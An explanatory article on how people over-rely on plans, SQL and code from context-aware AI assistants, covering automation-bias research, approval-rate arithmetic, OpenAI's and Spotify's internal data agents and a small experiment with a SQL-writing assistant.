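# How users over-rely on plans and code from context-aware AI assistants

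## What context-aware assistants do and what counts as over-reliance

A context-aware AI assistant reads the user's own data descriptions, code, documents or past queries before it answers or acts. Data analysts use these assistants for text-to-SQL, which means turning questions in ordinary language into queries in SQL, the standard database language. Programmers use them to plan and write changes to software. When the user has the final say, the assistant proposes something and the user approves, edits or rejects it. Over-reliance occurs when the user accepts wrong output that a reasonable check would have caught.

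Suppose an analyst at an online shop asks an assistant for monthly revenue. The assistant first reads the database's schema, which describes its tables, columns, data types and links, and finds one table of orders and another of refunds. It also reads queries that colleagues wrote for earlier reports. It then proposes a plan, a written list of the steps it will take: select the completed orders, join them to the refunds, subtract the refunds from the order amounts, and add up the results by month. It writes the SQL and waits for approval.

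The plan reads well, but the query contains a mistake. Suppose a customer bought goods for $100 and later received two refunds of $10 each. The join produces one row per refund, so the order appears twice. The query subtracts $10 from $100 in each row and reports $180 of revenue instead of $80. The database returns no error because the SQL is valid, and the chart looks normal, with slightly taller bars. This is a silent error, meaning a mistake in code or a query that runs normally and returns a plausible but wrong result. Counting the orders before and after the join would have exposed it in a couple of minutes.

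Programmers face the same kind of approval when they use coding agents, AI systems that read files, run commands and edit code over many steps with little input from the user. The main context for these agents is the repository, which stores a project's code and its history. Some agents have a plan mode, in which they can read code and propose changes but can't change code until the user approves a plan for the whole approach. Agents can also show permission prompts, where the user must approve a single command or file edit before it runs. A long session can produce dozens of these prompts.

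### The concern in older automation research

The worry about this sort of supervision comes from research on factories, ships and cockpits. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, looked at industrial plants where engineers had automated the controls and left an operator to watch for faults. Bainbridge argued that an operator will not monitor a system effectively once it has worked acceptably for a long time. Automatic control can also "camouflage" a failure by compensating for it until the problem is out of hand, so Bainbridge advised that "automatic systems should fail obviously". The doubled refund is a failure that is easy to miss. Lee and See, in *Trust in automation*, describe the cruise ship Royal Majesty, whose crew let it drift off course for 24 hours after its navigation system malfunctioned, until it ran aground. Psychologists use the term "automation bias" for the tendency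 to follow an automated aid instead of checking for oneself. A review of the experiments, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), found this bias in both novices and experts, and concluded that training and instructions do not prevent it.

### Trust, reliance and reasonable delegation

Lee and See distinguish trust from reliance: "trust is an attitude and reliance is a behavior." They define trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Reliance is acting on the assistant's output. An analyst may distrust the assistant and still approve its query because the report is due in ten minutes. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) lists saving time and reducing workload among the other reasons people rely on a system.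 Surveys of users' trust in an assistant are therefore a fairly poor measure of how often they accept its mistakes.

Researchers usually define over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) collects these definitions from 22 experimental papers. Calibrated reliance, which most of these papers call "appropriate" reliance, means accepting correct output and rejecting incorrect output. An analyst who under-relies on the assistant by rewriting every query by hand avoids its errors but also loses the benefit of its correct queries.

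The definition of over-reliance at the start of this section is narrower than the usual one because it requires that a reasonable check would have caught the error. It includes this condition because accepting output unchecked is often sensible. Suppose a full check of the revenue query takes 30 minutes, one query in ten is wrong, and the check catches eight errors out of ten. Checking then catches an error 8% of the time, so it saves time on average only if an undetected error would waste more than 30 / 0.08 = 375 minutes, a little over six hours. An error in a rough figure shared in a chat between colleagues would probably waste less than that, so skipping the check is reasonable delegation, but an error in the annual accounts would waste far more. Quicker checks can be worthwhile for much less serious errors: a two-minute check that catches only four errors in ten saves time once an error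 would waste more than 50 minutes.

Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, work out a general version of this calculation. In their model a worker decides whether to hand a task to an AI system and how much effort, s, to put into checking the result. The net gain from checking is

Φ(s) = (1 − p_a) · ((b + ℓ) · p_w − C_w) · φ(s) − C_v(s)

where:

- p_a is the probability that the AI gets the task right
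- φ(s) is the probability that effort s exposes an error
- b and ℓ are the worker's benefit from success and loss from failure
- p_w is the probability that the worker succeeds on redoing the task, and C_w is the cost of redoing it
- C_v(s) is the cost of the check itself.

The 375-minute figure comes from the same reasoning with the redoing left out.

The worker in the model has no bias or mistaken beliefs, but unchecked delegation can still leave the worker better off and the employer worse off, because the worker weighs their own benefit b and loss ℓ, not the employer's. A tiny difference in how well two people spot errors can also lead one to check delegated work and the other not to. The model describes an idealized worker and leaves open how many real offices behave this way, but it bears on what counts as reasonable reliance. If the standard were only what the reviewer stands to gain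 or lose, a great deal of carelessness would count as reasonable delegation. A better standard includes the harm to everyone who will use the number, most of whom never see the query behind it.

People seem to respond somewhat to the stakes. In work that Raees and Papangelis review, people are less prone to over-rely on AI when a mistake would do harm, such as sending a boss an unprofessional email, than when it would matter little, such as misjudging the sentiment of a tweet.

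### Why an approval rate is not an over-reliance rate

The easiest thing for a company to count is approvals. An approval rate is the share of all proposals, right or wrong, that users accept, and it mixes three quantities:

A = (1 − e)·c + e·w

Here A is the approval rate, e is the share of proposals that are wrong, c is the share of right proposals that users accept, and w is the share of wrong proposals that users accept. Over-reliance is a matter of w alone. (Strictly, w is an upper limit on it, because some accepted errors are ones that no reasonable check would have caught.)

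Suppose an assistant produces 100 plans and 10 of them are wrong. One reviewer reads carefully and rejects exactly those 10. Another rejects 10 at random, which on average removes one wrong plan and nine right ones.

| | Careful reviewer | Random reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Right plans accepted, out of 90 | 90 | about 81 |
| Wrong plans accepted, out of 10 | 0 | about 9 |
| c | 100% | 90% |
| w | 0% | 90% |
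| Approval rate A | 90% | 90% |
| Wrong plans among those approved | 0% | 10% |

Both reviewers approve 90% of the plans. One in ten of the plans the random reviewer approves is wrong, the same share as in the original pile, so the review rejects nine good plans without lowering the error rate. When the approval rate (A) is 90% and the share of plans that are wrong (e) is 10%, the share of wrong plans that are approved (w) could be anywhere from 0% to 100%.

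If the share of proposals that are wrong (e) is known, a very high approval rate (A) can show that users are accepting wrong proposals. The share of correct proposals they accept (c) can't exceed 1, so the share of wrong proposals they accept (w) must be at least 1 − (1 − A)/e. If users approve 97% of proposals and 10% are wrong, they accept at least 70% of the wrong ones. If only 2% are wrong, they could have rejected every wrong one and still approved 97% overall. But a log of approvals doesn't record which proposals were wrong, which also makes trends hard to interpret. If the assistant improves so that 2% of its plans are wrong instead of 10%, the approval rate of an equally careful reviewer rises from 90% to 98%, and in the log this looks much like a reviewer starting to skim.

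*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) formally draws a related distinction. It defines reliance as the probability that a person follows the AI's recommendation, and treats the difficulty of telling good recommendations from bad ones as a separate source of loss. The random reviewer and the careful one follow the assistant equally often and differ only in how well they tell good plans from bad ones.

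Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), about the company's coding agent, reports both kinds of figure. Users approve 97% of permission prompts. In a separate study, 1,053 paid testers each met one planted dangerous command, and 86.4% failed to block it. Only the second figure estimates w, and it comes from testers who were not working on their own projects.

### What it takes to measure the acceptance of wrong proposals

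To estimate w, a researcher has to know which proposals are wrong. One way is to have experts grade real proposals afterwards, but this is slow and yields few wrong proposals to study. If 100 plans have a 10% error rate, ten are wrong, and if users accept five of those, the true w could plausibly be anywhere from about 20% to 80%. Incident reports can't replace expert grading because they cover only the errors somebody noticed, and people tend not to notice silent errors.

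The other way to measure over-reliance is to plant errors. In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave 77 participants a chatbot with plausible false statements inserted into its answers. The tasks were ranking survival items, summarizing an article and planning a trip. The researchers measured how much of the false material ended up in each participant's final work, and logged clicks, scrolling and pasting. Participants who over-relied heavily tended to skip the task description and copy whole sections at a time. Some of them hesitated over a false statement, asked the chatbot a follow-up question, and then accepted it anyway, so asking the assistant about its answer doesn't necessarily mean the user has verified it.

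A study with planted errors measures over-reliance only if the errors resemble those the assistant really makes and a reasonable check could catch them. The frequency of errors probably matters too. Bainbridge cites vigilance experiments in which even highly motivated people could not keep watching a display for more than about half an hour when very little happened on it. If every third plan in a study is wrong, participants may stay more alert than they would in a working week where one plan in fifty is wrong, and the study would then understate w in daily use.

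The standard experiment also fits these assistants poorly. In 20 of the 22 papers that Raees and Papangelis examined, participants first gave their own answer, then saw the AI's advice, then decided again. This lets researchers distinguish a person who was persuaded by wrong advice from one who had already made the same mistake. But an analyst who asks for a query usually hasn't written one first, so researchers can't make that comparison. Plans are also rarely all right or all wrong. If the analyst accepts three steps and edits the fourth, a yes-or-no measure misses most of what happened, so Ibrahim and colleagues propose measuring how much of an output people keep, piece by piece. The formula for A has the same limitation because it treats each plan as simply right or wrong.

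Liu and colleagues point out that measures based on results can't distinguish "active rational reliance" from "passive blind compliance", so even a good estimate of w doesn't show which one occurred. Two analysts may both let the doubled refund through, one after deciding that a rough figure would do and the other without reading the query. To tell these cases apart, a study needs a record of what each analyst looked at and what they thought was at stake.

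### How the user's own context could change reliance

An assistant that reads the user's schemas and code could reduce or increase over-reliance. The clear benefit is that it makes fewer errors, which lowers e in the formula. An assistant that has seen the schema is less likely to invent a column, and one that has seen last year's revenue query may copy the correct treatment of refunds from it.

The errors that remain may be harder to see, though. A reviewer often spots a bad query because something in it looks odd, such as a table name nobody uses or a definition of "customer" from another company. An assistant that has read the team's work writes in the team's style, with the right table names and abbreviations, whether or not the logic is sound, so the reviewer loses that cue and w rises.

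What matters in the end is the product e·w, the share of all proposals that are both wrong and accepted. Say context cuts e from 10% to 4%. If w goes from 50% to 90% at the same time, accepted errors fall from 5 in 100 proposals to 3.6, and context has helped overall even though each remaining error is more likely to get through. If w started at 30%, accepted errors rise from 3 to 3.6. With this cut in e, context does net harm only if w grows by a factor of more than 2.5. (These numbers are invented, and no measurement stands behind them.)

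Context could also lower w. If an assistant shows which old query it took a definition from, the reviewer has something specific to compare, so the check takes less work. By the arithmetic above, easier checks are worth making far more often.

Some existing work supports the pessimistic view. Ibrahim and colleagues argue that as AI systems become more capable, their outputs become more convincing, which makes the remaining mistakes harder to detect. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) suggests that plausible plans misled participants into trusting an agent that was wrong, though their tasks were everyday ones such as booking flights and making payments. Data work seems especially vulnerable. People often run an analysis to learn a number they don't have, so they have no expected value to compare a wrong figure with. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants*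 (O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty, 2026) similarly notes that scientists often write code without knowing what the correct result should look like.

None of this tests the effect of context itself, so the claim that context lowers e while raising w is still a hypothesis. The deployments and experiments of 2025 and 2026 bear on different parts of it. The most direct test would be to plant the same errors in proposals from two assistants, only one of which had read the project, and compare how many errors reviewers accepted from each.

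## How OpenAI's data agent reads schemas, past queries and pipeline code

OpenAI has an internal agent that answers employees' questions about the company's own data. Employees ask in ordinary language, often in Slack. The agent finds the relevant tables, writes and runs the SQL, and replies with an answer and a short explanation. *Inside OpenAI’s in-house data agent* (Xu, Suresh and Tang, 2026) describes the version in use in January 2026, when OpenAI's data platform held more than 600 petabytes in about 70,000 datasets and had more than 3,500 internal users. By May the platform had grown to 1,500 petabytes in 90,000 datasets, with about 4,000 users, according to ByteByteGo's *How OpenAI Built Its Data Agent* (2026).

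Those user numbers cover the whole platform, and some of these people may never use the agent. OpenAI gave a partial count for the agent itself in September 2026. Nearly all product staff and more than two thirds of the sales and marketing staff use it, according to 李 in *OpenAI推出数据智能体，一句话把企业数据变成分析和Dashboard*.

With this many tables, choosing the right one is often harder than writing the query. Many tables look alike but differ in one respect, such as whether they include logged-out users, adjust for fraud or cover all of the traffic. In *AI Agents to Make Sense of Data at OpenAI*, a December 2025 conference talk, Xu warns that missing one such difference can make an answer wrong by a factor of ten. OpenMetadata's *How OpenAI Built Their Self-Service AI Data Agent* gives an extreme case, in which an AI agent put the number of ChatGPT users at 5,062,338 when the real number was 800 million.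 Anyone at OpenAI would probably notice that mistake, but few would notice a user count that was 10% too low because the table left out logged-out users.

### Six layers of context

The agent uses six kinds of information about the company's data. Suppose an employee asks how many people used ChatGPT each day last week.

The agent starts with the schema, which it needs to write valid SQL. It also reads each table's lineage, a record of which tables feed into it and which ones it feeds. Past queries show how colleagues usually join the tables, but most are poor models to copy. Emma Tang, who heads the team that built the agent, told VentureBeat that the query history is mostly people looking at the first ten rows of a table. The team first gave the agent all past queries, which worked badly, then began ranking them by trustworthiness. ByteByteGo explains that queries behind popular dashboards,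 usually the work of data scientists, now rank highest.

For the question about daily users, this information would turn up several tables with a column of user IDs, but it wouldn't show which ones leave out people who weren't logged in. That detail can come from human annotations, in which the people responsible for a table explain what it means to the business and what to watch out for.

Annotations go out of date, though, and Xu calls updating them by hand across 70,000 tables "incredibly tedious". When an annotation is missing or stale, the agent drafts a new one for the data team to confirm, according to OpenMetadata, whose data catalogue stores them. Some of the "human" annotations are therefore AI text that a person approved.

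Taking definitions from code avoids the upkeep. A pipeline is the set of programs that builds a table from other data, and OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, reads the pipeline code much as a coding agent explores a repository before planning a change. It determines what one row stands for, which columns identify a row, how often the table is updated, and when another table would be a better choice. It can find, for example, that a table covers only traffic from OpenAI's own ChatGPT products, even if nobody wrote that down. Codex does this every night in batches of 100 to 200 tables, spending five to ten minutes on each. In Xu and colleagues' diagram, only popular tables go through this process, so the data agent may know less about rarely used ones.

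Code explains how a pipeline produces a number, but usually not why the number changed. To find out why, the agent searches company documents in Slack, Google Docs and Notion (a note-taking program). These documents cover product launches, outages, internal code names and the official definitions of metrics. One employee asked why use of connectors, which link ChatGPT to other services, had dipped in December. The agent found that a logging fault had begun on 13 November 2025 and that the company had undercounted connector use since then, which someone with only the table would have mistaken for a real decline.

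The agent's memory stores corrections that are hard to find anywhere else. In Xu's example, a user explains that "daily active users" should here mean people who sent at least one message, excluding external users, with days counted in Pacific time. Once someone saves this correction, the agent applies it to later questions. Memory also saves time. On a question about daily users of ChatGPT's image generator, the agent was still working after more than 22 minutes without memory, but finished in 1 minute 22 seconds when its memory included which tables to use.

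All of this information can be missing or stale, for instance if an employee created the table that morning. The agent can then query the data warehouse directly to see what the table contains. It can also consult the systems that schedule and run the pipelines.

### The daily pipeline and retrieval

A language model can't read the schemas and query histories of 70,000 tables at once, so OpenAI prepares most of this material in advance. A daily job merges the usage records, annotations and code-derived definitions into one description per table. An embedding model then turns each description into a vector, a long list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings.

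The same model also turns each question into a vector. The system retrieves the table descriptions whose vectors are closest to it and combines this search with exact text matching, which presumably helps with code names and table names. It adds relevant memories and passages from company documents, which it embeds and stores separately. The system then gives all this text to the language model that writes the answer, a method engineers call retrieval-augmented generation.

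Retrieval narrows tens of thousands of tables to a few, and the model then has to choose the right one. Two tables that differ only in whether they include logged-out users will have nearly identical descriptions and therefore nearly identical vectors, so the system will probably retrieve both. Tang told VentureBeat that finding the right table is "the biggest problem with this agent".

In OpenAI's tests, the agent did better with less context, provided that the context was accurate and well selected. The team found the same with tools, the functions that the agent can call to search documents or run queries. With about 40 tools, the agent often picked the wrong one, so the team cut the number to about 13.

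### One question from wording to summary

Xu demonstrated the agent on a public dataset of New York taxi trips from 2016. The agent had to find which pairs of pickup and drop-off ZIP codes had the most unreliable travel times, meaning the largest gap between typical and worst-case times, and when this happened.

The agent searched the internal documentation, found the trip table and read its schema. It drew up a step-by-step plan that included comparing the 50th and 95th percentiles of trip duration. (Half of all trips take no longer than the 50th percentile, and 95% take no longer than the 95th.) It wrote and ran several queries, adjusting its thresholds when the results weren't what it was looking for. Its final summary listed the most unreliable pairs and the worst times, which were weekday rush-hour mornings and late nights. The summary also included the year and time zone of the data,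 the SQL and a link to the raw results.

The summary also defined reliability as the 95th percentile divided by the 50th. That is a sensible measure, but the question asked for the largest gap, which most people would probably read as a difference in minutes. Suppose one route has a 50th percentile of 10 minutes and a 95th of 30, while another has 40 and 80. The first has the higher ratio, 3 against 2, but the second has the larger gap, 40 minutes against 20. The agent's choice of measure can therefore change which route ranks first. A user who read the definition could object to it, but only after the analysis was finished.

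Users see the agent's plan and reasoning while it works, and they can interrupt to redirect it. None of OpenAI's accounts mentions a step, like the one in a coding agent's plan mode, where the user must approve the plan before the agent runs its queries. With the data agent, the user's main decision is whether to believe the answer and use it.

### The self-correction loop and the errors it can miss

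The agent checks its intermediate results. If a query returns zero rows, it looks for a wrong join or filter, changes the query and tries again. Xu gives the example of joining two tables on the wrong key, the column that should match between them. No rows match, so the agent goes back to the schemas to find a better key. Users used to do this debugging themselves, and Xu and colleagues write that the loop "shifts iteration from the user into the agent itself".

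This works when an error leaves a visible sign. But Xu and colleagues also list errors that can "silently invalidate results", including joins that match many rows on each side, filters applied at the wrong stage, and missing values that a query doesn't handle. The following example of duplicated rows is hypothetical.

A shop has two orders. Order A is worth $100 and went out in two shipments, and order B is worth $50 and went out in one. A manager asks for the total value of shipped orders, and an assistant writes:

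```sql
SELECT SUM(orders.amount)
FROM orders
JOIN shipments ON shipments.order_id = orders.order_id;
```

The join produces one row per shipment:

| Order | Shipment | Order amount |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | $100 |
| A | 2 | $100 |
| B | 3 | $50 |
| **Sum** | | **$250** |

The correct total is $150. The query ran without an error and $250 is a believable number for a small shop, so nothing prompts the agent to check the result. In general, the query multiplies each order's amount by its number of shipments, then adds up the results. If larger orders go out in more shipments, as they probably do, the total is inflated by a factor greater than the average number of shipments per order. If the inflation is about the same every month, the monthly growth rates will be about right even though every monthly total is wrong.

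Simple checks can miss this too. Suppose a third order, C, is worth $100 and hasn't shipped yet, and the manager wants the value of all orders. The true total is now $250. The join drops order C because it has no shipment and counts order A twice, so the query still returns $250. The row count also matches, with three orders before the join and three rows after it. The total is right by luck and will be wrong as soon as order C ships. To catch the fault, someone has to check whether any order ID appears more than once in the joined rows.

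The layers of context could prevent such an error. The agent should learn from Codex's notes on what one row stands for that the shipments table can have several rows per order, and a trusted past query may show how to join the orders and shipments tables correctly. But the agent has to use this context when it writes the query, because it can't detect the error from the result.

OpenAI's agent does look for duplicates when it has a reason to. In another of Xu's examples, an employee asked what had caused a jump in ChatGPT's weekly users in late March. The agent checked its table against a dashboard and a Notion document, considered whether the company had logged some activity twice, and ruled that out. It traced the rise to the launch of ChatGPT's image generator and confirmed the timing on the web. The jump gave the agent a reason to suspect double counting, but an inflated total that looks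 ordinary would not.

The model also rates its own work at the end of each task. Tang told VentureBeat that it is "fairly good" at this but gave no figures. A model that missed the duplicate shipments when writing the query could easily miss them again when rating it.

### Decisions that pass from the user to the agent

An analyst who writes a query by hand has to choose a table, a definition and a period, but an employee who asks the agent can leave all of these choices to it.

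The agent often settles on a table too soon. Tang described this overconfidence to VentureBeat as "a really big problem", and her team now instructs the model to compare more candidates before it starts the analysis. Even when the agent chooses carefully, it can misjudge what the user wants. In one of OpenAI's tests, it used a curated table when the expected answer came from the raw one, because it thought the question was about a dashboard. When an employee has no access to the best table, the agent either points this out or uses a similar table that the employee can read, so two colleagues could ask the same question and get different numbers.

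Definitions cause the same difficulty. Unless someone has saved a correction, the agent has to use documents and past queries to work out what counts as an "active" user.

When a question is unclear, the agent asks the user to clarify. If the user doesn't reply, it picks a default and continues. For example, if a question about business growth doesn't specify a date range, the agent may assume the last seven or the last 30 days. If sales rose for three weeks and then fell in the fourth, those two defaults could lead to opposite answers.

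When a user corrects the agent, or the agent learns something during a conversation, it offers to save this to memory, and the user confirms. A memory can be personal or global, and Xu also mentions one for each Slack channel. A global memory changes later answers for everyone, including people who never saw the conversation. The user who confirms it is probably thinking of their own question, and a memory that is correct for that question may be wrong for others. For instance, a rule to leave out external users could be correct for the product they asked about but not for another.

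Xu acknowledged that "there are bad memories too, absolutely". The team removes bad or redundant ones in a separate clean-up job, and the model can ignore a memory that doesn't fit the question. When an audience member asked how OpenAI keeps memories from making answers worse, she mentioned the clean-up, some auditing and reading the agent's reasoning. The team was still looking into tests for memory.

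### What users can inspect and how OpenAI tests the agent

With each answer, the agent summarizes its assumptions and steps, shows which tables it chose and why, and links to the results of its queries. A user can therefore see that the agent measured "growth" over the last 30 days, or defined reliability as a ratio.

It's harder to find a fault in the SQL this way. In the shipment example, the query returns a single figure, $250, so a link to the result would only repeat it. To find the fault, the user would have to understand the join or run another query. Real queries are also much longer. Xu and colleagues show one with more than 180 lines and say it isn't easy to tell whether it joins the right tables. In her talk, Xu showed a 160-line query and said she had "no idea if it's wrong or not".

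OpenAI first offered the agent mainly to data scientists, because they knew best what a right answer might look like, and later opened it to the rest of the company, including finance and sales. According to Xu, many people start a few questions and come back later for the answers, so they aren't there to interrupt when the agent goes wrong. In *OpenAI's new data agent skips a benchmark* (Kerner, 2026), Arpan Shah, a manager at OpenAI, says that a year earlier only a very small fraction of data questions got an answer without someone stepping in, whereas now everyone at the company can answer their own. Tang's team estimates that this saves two to four hours per query. But the colleague who used to write the query could also notice that the question was ambiguous or the number looked odd.

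OpenAI tests the agent with questions for which an employee has written a reference query. The test system sends the question to the agent, runs the SQL that comes back, and compares both the SQL and its result with the reference. The same query can be written correctly in many ways, so the system first converts each query into a syntax tree, which represents its structure and removes minor differences in wording. A language model then grades the answer and explains the grade. It allows differences that don't matter, such as an extra column. The team runs these tests continuously during development to catch changes that make the agent worse.

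If the shipment question were in the test set, the comparison would expose the error, because the reference query would return $150. But the team picks common or especially important questions, such as the number of weekly ChatGPT users. The agent is also likely to have good past queries and many corrections for these questions, so its error rate on unusual questions could be much higher.

The tests estimate how often the agent is wrong (e in the earlier formula) on a selected set of questions, but OpenAI hasn't published the scores. Researchers have measured how often people miss errors in SQL that an assistant wrote, but OpenAI has released no figures on how often its employees check the agent's answers or how many wrong ones they accept. Employees can flag wrong answers or vote them down, but this feedback covers only the errors they notice.

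In September 2026 OpenAI launched a version of the agent for other companies. Its product page, *ChatGPT Work for Data Teams*, advertises "no specialized skills required". The agent can also take follow-up actions, such as sharing results through other programs, once the user approves them. OpenAI published no accuracy figure for this version either. Shah told Kerner that the new version combines context from a customer's existing tools on the fly and doesn't build a lasting context layer. A company with poorly documented tables may therefore get worse answers than OpenAI's own staff.

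### Spotify's data assistant

Spotify has a similar assistant called Vedder and a similar number of datasets, more than 70,000. *Encoding Your Domain Expert* reports that over 2,100 employees have used Vedder since August 2025, in more than 13,000 conversations. Like OpenAI's agent, Vedder writes and runs SQL and shows the query and its sources with the answer.

Spotify relies more on experts to choose the context. It divides its data into 177 subject areas, each with a named team that selects the tables, writes the documentation and approves every example query that the assistant learns from. Spotify considered taking the examples from its query history and having a language model infer the question behind each query. When it showed experts these pairs of questions and queries, they accepted only 12.5% of them. The rest included debugging sessions, one-off explorations, queries on the wrong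 table, and queries that were technically correct but taught a bad pattern. This fits OpenAI's experience that most past queries are poor examples, and it suggests that an assistant that learned from all of them would copy many bad patterns.

The experts review the examples, not the individual answers, so an employee who asks Vedder a question still has to judge the result alone. More than a quarter of its users had never written SQL, so showing them the query probably does little to help them check the answer. Vedder does tell users when no subject area covers their question, and they can use that warning without reading any code. Spotify also shows the experts the questions, answers and SQL from their area, so they can catch mistakes that the user missed. The company doesn't report how often they do, or how many of Vedder's answers are wrong.

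## Analysts using an assistant that writes SQL

OpenAI and Spotify haven't published how many wrong answers their employees accept, but a small experiment gives some idea of how analysts do with such an assistant. In *Natural Language Interfaces for Databases*, Ipeirotis and Zheng (2025) gave the same 12 questions to 20 people who knew SQL. Ten used an assistant that wrote the queries, and ten wrote their own. Those with the assistant worked faster but answered fewer questions correctly, though with so few people the difference in accuracy could be chance.

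### The assistant and the tasks

The participants were data analysts, business-intelligence professionals and graduate students. Ipeirotis and Zheng hired them through Upwork, a freelancing site, and assigned them to the two groups at random. The questions came from BIRD, a public benchmark that pairs plain-language questions with databases and reference SQL queries. The questions covered three databases, on books, world geography and US legislators.

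Each question came with a hint that named the columns and operations to use, a level of help that analysts rarely get at work. For "Which customer has made the most orders?", the hint defined "most orders" as `MAX(COUNT(order_id))`.

The assistant was a commercial product whose vendor asked to stay anonymous. It ran on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, in spring 2025. For each question, it read the database's schema and a fixed set of five to ten example questions with their SQL. It had no query history, pipeline code or company documents, so it worked with much less context than OpenAI's own data agent.

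The assistant first proposed tables that seemed relevant, and the user picked which ones it should use. GPT-4o then wrote a query, and the software checked that it would run. Users never saw queries that failed this check. If the query passed, the SQL appeared in an editable box beside the question. The user could edit it, ask for another version or request changes in a chat. The query ran only when the user pressed a button, and the results appeared in a table below.

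The user therefore had to approve the tables, the query and then the answer, but never saw a written plan. The software's check also did not catch silent errors.

The other ten participants wrote their SQL in the standard web editor of Snowflake, a cloud data warehouse. Both groups queried the same data on the same warehouse.

### Less time, but no sign of better accuracy

| | With the assistant | By hand |
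|---|---|---|
| Average time per query | 418 seconds | 629 seconds |
| Correct answers | 55 of 120 (46%) | 77 of 120 (64%) |
| Correct answers, leaving out one session of timeouts | 54 of 108 (50%) | 77 of 120 (64%) |
| Correct answers per hour | 4.6 | 4.2 |

The assistant cut the time per query by 31% (p = 0.03), with a 95% confidence interval from 4% to 51%. This estimate comes from a model that gives less weight to a few extremely slow queries, one of which took a participant 91 minutes by hand.

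The 18-point gap in accuracy is less certain (p = 0.08). If the two ways of working were equally accurate, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 8% of the time. The confidence interval runs from 39 points worse with the assistant to 2 points better. The assistant timed out on 11 of the 12 tasks for one participant, and without that session the gap shrinks to 14 points (p = 0.14). The difference in correct answers per hour could easily be due to chance (p = 0.77).

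The assistant probably saved time and is unlikely to have made people much more accurate. It may have made them a lot less accurate, but 20 people aren't enough to tell.

The first version of the paper reported the opposite result, a gain in accuracy. Ipeirotis and Zheng later couldn't trace those figures to any graded answers, so they regraded every submitted query from the raw data and dropped the earlier result.

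### Wrong answers that looked right

Silent errors made up 34 of the 65 wrong answers with the assistant and 26 of the 43 by hand. Most of the others failed visibly, with an error message, an empty result or no answer.

Excluding submissions with no answer, 63% of wrong answers with the assistant were silent errors, compared with 62% by hand. Wrong SQL from the assistant was therefore no more likely to look plausible than wrong SQL from a person, but there was more of it. Without the session of timeouts, 31% of the assistant group's submissions were silent errors, compared with 22% by hand. Silent errors account for about 10 of the remaining 14 points in the accuracy gap.

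One of the easiest questions was "How many authors are named Adam?" The reference query counts names that begin with "Adam". Four of the ten people with the assistant submitted a query that counts names with "Adam" anywhere in them. In SQL the two differ by one character, a percent sign, which stands for any text:

| Search pattern | What it matches | Authors counted |
|---|---|---|
| `'Adam%'` | Names that begin with "Adam" | 21 |
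| `'%Adam%'` | Names that contain "Adam" anywhere | 39 |

The second pattern also counts people with the surname Adams, such as Douglas Adams, Abigail Adams and Ansel Adams. The database returns 39 without an error, and few people know how many people named Adam a book database should contain. A user could have caught the mistake in under a minute by listing the names instead of counting them.

The hint for this question was itself wrong. It gave the pattern `'Adam'` without a percent sign, which excludes the author Adam-Troy Castro, but the reference query includes him. Six participants followed the hint literally and lost the point, five of them working by hand. If their answers are counted as correct, the accuracy gap widens to 47% versus 68% (p = 0.05).

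Some newer models still make the same mistake. Sarı's *AIM-Text-to-SQL Benchmark*, a November 2026 test of more than 70 models, gives an example that asks which state Mercer University is in. Two of the eight models shown, MiniMax M3.1 Flash and GLM 5.3, searched for `'%Mercer%'` and also found Mercer County Community College in New Jersey. A user would see the extra college in that result, but not if the query returned only a count.

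### From exploring the schema to checking the query

Participants talked aloud as they worked, and 11 recordings were clear enough to analyse, four of people using the assistant and seven of people writing SQL by hand. All seven who wrote their own SQL explored the schema first, six by browsing the tables and one by querying the database's list of tables. Of the four who used the assistant, one opened and read the tables before most queries, another did some looking beforehand and some checking afterwards, and two checked specific columns mainly after the assistant had written the query.

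Ipeirotis and Zheng conclude that the assistant moved work from building the query to checking it. To check queries, its users looked at the schema on nearly every task, and one tested the inner part of a query by switching off the rest. But the same person also judged a query correct before verifying it, saying "Okay yes, the query given by the AI is correct" and then "I will just verify it quickly."

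Checking a query afterwards may be a weaker safeguard than exploring the data first. An analyst who scrolls through the authors table before writing anything sees that first names and surnames share a column, and may well come across an Adams. If the analyst starts from a finished query, they see its assumptions instead. It uses the right table and column and its pattern contains "Adam", so it seems to match the question. Missing tables are probably even harder to notice, because the query lists only the tables it uses.

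The experiment didn't test this explanation, but some of its results are consistent with it. Users working by hand checked the schema more often per minute on easy and medium tasks, while the two groups checked about equally often on hard tasks. The accuracy gap was also larger on easy and medium tasks (22.5 points each) than on hard ones (10 points). One group had only four recordings, so these patterns could easily be due to chance.

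The participants also could not tell when they had succeeded. People in the assistant group voiced satisfaction during 23 tasks and got 10 of them wrong. People working by hand voiced satisfaction during 75 tasks and got 26 wrong. In both groups, answers to these tasks were not reliably more accurate than answers to the rest. Some remarks were about a single step and not the final answer, so they are a rough measure of confidence.

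### Whether people relied on the assistant too much

The experiment can't show whether over-reliance caused the lower accuracy, because it recorded the queries people submitted, not the ones the assistant first wrote. People may have accepted bad queries because they came from the assistant, or GPT-4o may have written so many bad queries that even careful users couldn't repair them all.

Leaving out the timeouts, half of users' final answers were wrong, which is consistent with different degrees of over-reliance. Assuming users never broke a correct query, the assistant could have been wrong half the time with users catching none of its errors, or wrong 80% of the time with users correcting three of every eight. Over-reliance would be total in the first case but only partial in the second. Even for the Adam query, GPT-4o may not have written the faulty pattern in all four cases, since users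 could edit the SQL.

The hints complicate the comparison further. People with the assistant could paste a hint into their request, while people working by hand got the exact column names without searching for them. It's unclear which group gained more. Hints also gave the assistant's users something to check its queries against. On the Adam question, for example, the wrong query had two percent signs, while the hint on the screen had none.

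Pay may also have affected the results. Everyone received $100 however many answers they got right, so leaving an answer unchecked didn't reduce their pay. This applied to both groups, but probably not equally, because it's easier to accept a finished query than to give up on a half-written one. Under Huang and colleagues' model, skipping the check could have been a sensible choice for workers who lost nothing by being wrong, though an analyst whose name is on the report has more reason to check.

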